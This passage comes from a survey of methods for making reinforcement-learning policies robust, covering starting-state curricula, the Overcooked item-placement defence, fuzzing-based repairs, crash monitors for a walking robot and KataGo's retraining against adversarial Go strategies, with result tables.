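where rank 1 has the largest error and a smaller $\beta$ favours the top of the list more strongly. With three levels and $\beta=1$, the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%. The method also gives some weight to levels it hasn't replayed recently, because their scores may be out of date.

A rule that selects starts by prediction error can overlook a start from which the agent always fails. If the agent earns no reward there and correctly predicts none, the error is zero, so the agent rarely practices from that start. This is useful when the start is unsolvable, but the agent would also get little practice from a solvable one.

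In two-player games, an agent's performance depends on the opponent as well as the level. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a curriculum that chooses the environment and the other player together. Researchers usually test curricula on levels the agent hasn't seen, which shows whether it has memorised its training levels but provides little information about rare failures.

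### Starts from earlier trajectories

Lan and colleagues tried two ways to prepare agents for their relay test, in which an agent takes over a robot from a "stranger". One begins most training episodes from states reached by other trained agents. The other, self-trajectory augmentation, uses states that the agent itself reached earlier in training.

Self-trajectory augmentation first has to find states that are probably solvable. It scores a state by the sum of the next 50 rewards,

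$$\text{score}(s_t)=\sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i$$

and stores the state if its score is high compared with others from the latest round of training. To begin an episode, it draws up to five stored states, leaving out any whose scores now look poor, and picks the one with the lowest current estimate of future reward. The agent therefore practises from states that it once handled well but is now less sure about.

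The table gives failure rates in per cent for agents trained with SAC.

| Robot and stranger | No extra starts | States from 16 other agents | Agent's own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 38.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| Humanoid, robust PPO | 83.8 | 58.1 | 25.2 |
| Walker, SAC | 26.9 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Hopper, SAC | 32.6 | 2.6 | 9.8 |

The agent's own states worked better on the humanoid, while other agents' states worked better on the two simpler robots. Elsewhere, the paper reports the last two figures in the right-hand column as 9.6 and 14.1, apparently for the same setting, but this doesn't change the pattern. Using 16 other agents also takes about 17 times as much training, because it requires training them first.

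Retraining on a narrow set of extra starting states can raise a policy's failure rate. When the extra states came from only one other agent, the humanoid's failure rate when taking over from unfamiliar SAC agents rose from 38% to 56%, which Lan and colleagues suggest was due to overfitting to that one agent. The method of choosing among the agent's own stored states also matters. The humanoid failed 19.7% of the time when the state was picked at random, but 5.8% when the method picked the least promising of five.

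Retraining did not hurt ordinary performance. The humanoid's average return from its usual starting states rose from 5,650 to 5,899. The relay test is a fair check for memorisation because the states from stranger agents were new to the retrained agents. But nobody searched for states that would make the retrained agents fall, so their worst-case performance is unknown.

### The Overcooked defence

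Wang and Liu ran the most useful controlled comparison of these remedies, using their attack that places up to three items in a kitchen before play begins. Their own defence has two stages because reinforcement learning alone may not improve an agent that never earns points. It makes actions more likely when they earn more than expected, and such an agent has none. In the Cross layout, undefended self-play agents averaged 5.0 points against the attack, equivalent to one soup every four games at the game's usual 20 points per soup.

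The first stage is supervised. Wang and Liu record 20 games in the normal kitchen, edit extra items into the recorded observations, and train the agent to act there roughly as it did before. This is reasonable because an onion on a counter seldom stops the cooks from following their usual route. An exact copy would teach the agent to ignore the items completely, so they soften the target probabilities:

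$$\pi^{T}(a)\propto \pi(a)^{1/T},\qquad T=1.5$$

Probabilities of 90% and 10% become 81% and 19%, so the agent still favours the same action but retraining can change that preference more easily. Another term in the training loss keeps its behaviour in the normal kitchen close to the original.

The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning for eight million steps, starting from a mixture of the normal kitchen and altered ones. Each agent's altered kitchens include the five best from the attack and five random ones. The table gives mean scores in Cross for self-play agents.

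| Training | Normal kitchen | Random items | Chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training in the normal kitchen | 399.5 | 36.1 | 5.0 |
| RADIAL | 287.6 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Varied starts | 391.7 | 173.3 | 90.8 |
| Two-stage method | 459.7 | 279.4 | 196.3 |

RADIAL is a defence against small observation perturbations. Wang and Liu used it to train a network to withstand changes of up to 1/255 in each input, but adding an onion can change an input from 0 to 1, so it is unsurprising that RADIAL helped so little. It also lowered the normal score by more than a quarter. Items chosen by the attack did no more damage to the RADIAL network than random ones, so the attack's gradients may have been a poor guide to that network's weaknesses.

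Training on varied starts accounted for most of the improvement in several layouts. With chosen items, it scored higher than the two-stage method in two of the six layouts (221 to 197 in Coordination Ring and 154 to 138 in Double Rings), and the two were nearly level in Matrix. The two-stage method was clearly better only in Cross and Clear Div. With random items or none, however, the two-stage method scored higher in all six.

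The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the supervised stage. The two-stage method started with agents that could already cook, while the varied-starts agents seem to have trained on varied starts from the beginning. Some of the two-stage method's advantage may therefore come from learning the normal task first.

Wang and Liu imply, but don't state, that they ran the attack again on each retrained agent. The results fit this, because chosen items still did more harm than random ones, which would be surprising if the agent had just practised in the same kitchens. The search was therefore probably a new one, though with the same crude approximation and limit of three items. Even with these limits, the best self-play agents lost 57% of their normal score in Cross.

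### Feeding bugs back during training

*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper by Eniser, Lin and colleagues, tests the policy throughout training instead of repairing it afterwards. Before training, a fuzzer generates 500 or 1,000 pairs of harder and easier starts, as in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*. If the policy earns less from the easier start than from the harder one in all of several repeated runs, the easier start counts as a bug state, meaning the policy could have done better from it.

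The method runs these tests after every 2% of training and adds the bug states to a list. A start that fails several tests appears several times, so training is more likely to pick it. The probability of beginning an episode from the list is

$$p^*=\alpha(1-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the average change in reward from one episode to the next, as a fraction of the highest reward, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. If rewards typically change by 10%, 45% of episodes begin from bug states. When rewards swing more wildly, the method returns to ordinary starts more often.

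Across six tasks, the number of bug states fell clearly in two (Lunar Lander and a highway-driving task) and slightly in two more. The results for BipedalWalker and a road intersection were mixed. Eniser and colleagues suspect that on hard tasks the policy loses its ability to handle ordinary starts while it trains on bug states, then loses what it learned from the bug states. Training on bug states also produced high-reward policies slightly less often.

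The initial conditions used for training came from the same pool used to count bugs, so even the two clear successes may partly reflect memorisation. Counting bugs on a second pool, generated after training, would have been an easy improvement.

### Repairs tested by fuzzing again

Pang and colleagues repaired the ACAS Xu aircraft networks with 13,600 frames from crashes found by MDPFuzz and as many from random encounters. They labelled the crash frames by hand with actions that would avoid the collision. In a new 12-hour run, MDPFuzz found 29 crashes, down from 139 before the repair. The average reward from 3,000 ordinary starts stayed the same.

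This is a good result, but the policy was not trained with reinforcement learning. A person can also label the correct turn for an aircraft much more easily than the correct motor speeds for four joints of a walking robot.

Kang and colleagues tried to repair a reinforcement learning policy for BipedalWalker. For each of six testing methods, they mixed 10,000 recorded steps from crashes with 90,000 ordinary steps. Training sampled each crash step ten times as often as an ordinary one, so a little over half of all samples came from crashes. The walker learned from recordings of its falls rather than by trying the bad terrains again. These recordings show which actions went wrong but not necessarily which would have worked.

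They then ran another 12 hours of testing on each repaired policy, with the same method and with the other five. The table shows the change in the number of crashes found, then the results on 1,000 random terrains, where the original policy failed 1.6% of the time. The last column shows the share of terrains where the repaired policy failed and the original did not.

| Crashes used for repair | Same method | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Failure rate | New failures |
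|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | −24% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | −20% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | +26% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| G-Model | −14% | +28% | +15% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | −7% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| QDFuzz | −42% | +15% | +31% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

QDFuzz's repair looks by far the best when QDFuzz is also used to test the repaired policy. However, random testing and MDPFuzz found more crashes after that repair than before it. Searching again with the same fuzzer can therefore be badly misleading, because the repair may have removed only the failures that this fuzzer tends to find.

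Retraining on the crashes SeqDivFuzz found was the only repair that reduced the number of crashes under all six testing methods, by 2% to 80%, even though SeqDivFuzz had found just 85 crashes. Kang and colleagues credit the variety of its tests. Retraining on MDPFuzz's crashes did nearly as well, reducing crashes under every method except SeqDivFuzz, where the counts are so small that the increase could be chance. All of these results are single counts, with no estimate of how much they would vary between repeated repairs.

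Repairing the walker's policy with MDPFuzz's crashes did not clearly improve its performance on 1,000 random terrains. The repair fixed 12 failures but introduced nine others, leaving 13 in total. In all six cases, about 70% to 90% of the failures after repair were new.

The walker's gait may be so sensitive that almost any change to the weights changes which terrains make it fall. Kang and colleagues could have tested this by fine-tuning the policy on ordinary steps alone. If that had removed and introduced as many failures as fine-tuning with the crash data did, the crash data would explain little of either effect.

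### Monitors trained on crashes

Researchers can also use crashes to train a monitor that warns when a policy is about to fail, without changing the policy itself. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on the observations and actions from the last 25 steps before a fall and from 25-step segments of successful walks. Its accuracy was 97% to 100% on crashes from the method that supplied its training data and 93% to 100% on crashes from other methods. A classifier that always answered "no crash" would have scored about 70%.

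These monitors work on crashes from searches they weren't trained on, while most of the repairs didn't generalize that way. But the task is easier than it sounds, since a robot 25 steps from hitting the ground may already be toppling. A warning is useful only if the policy or a backup controller can still recover, and the accuracy figures don't measure whether the warnings come that early.

False alarms are also a bigger problem in use than in the test, where 30% of samples were crashes. At a typical false-positive rate of 0.24%, a monitor that checked twelve separate stretches in each of 1,000 walks would raise about 28 false alarms, while only 16 of the walks would end in a fall.

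Pang and colleagues built a monitor that uses the network's neuron activations. For each of their models, it ranked an abnormal state above a normal one at least 78% of the time. They tested it on held-out activations from the same collection of crashes rather than from a new search.

### KataGo's retraining

KataGo has been tested harder than any other retrained policy discussed here. After the ring attack became public, its developer began starting some self-play training games from hand-written board positions based on the attack. These made up 0.08% of games from December 2022, and later a few tenths of a per cent as Go players contributed more positions.

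Tseng and colleagues report that the retrained KataGo network from December 2023 never lost to the original adversary. They then trained new adversaries against it. One used a version of the ring attack. Another found the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't capture one back because of a rule against repeating board positions. This can bring a dead group of the adversary's stones back to life.

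KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training, but Tseng and colleagues found another ring attack that beat the May 2024 network. They also tried their own defence, in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training over nine rounds. When KataGo trained, 18% of its games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play.

The table shows how new attacks fared. The 27% figure comes from the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

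| Retrained network | New attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a tenth round of attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

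Retraining helped. New attacks won less often than the original attack had against an undefended network, especially when KataGo searched further ahead. But the network never learned to handle rings in general. After nine rounds of training, it usually beat every adversary it had trained against but remained vulnerable to the next new one. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the larger ring attack and, after two failed attempts, used it by hand to beat the December 2023 network running at 4,096 search steps per move.

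Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program robust, but they would need ways to find attacks with less computation, or a program that learns more from each one.

A different network design might help defend against the ring attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines the usual convolutional layers, which mostly detect local patterns, with transformer layers that can relate distant parts of the board. On 24 recorded games by the original ring adversary, the paper's measure of the attack's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%.

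However, a program that withstands those old attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. The transformer-based program that Tseng and colleagues built lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary when it used 512 search steps per move. After they trained that adversary further against it, the program lost 78%, even with 65,536 steps per move.
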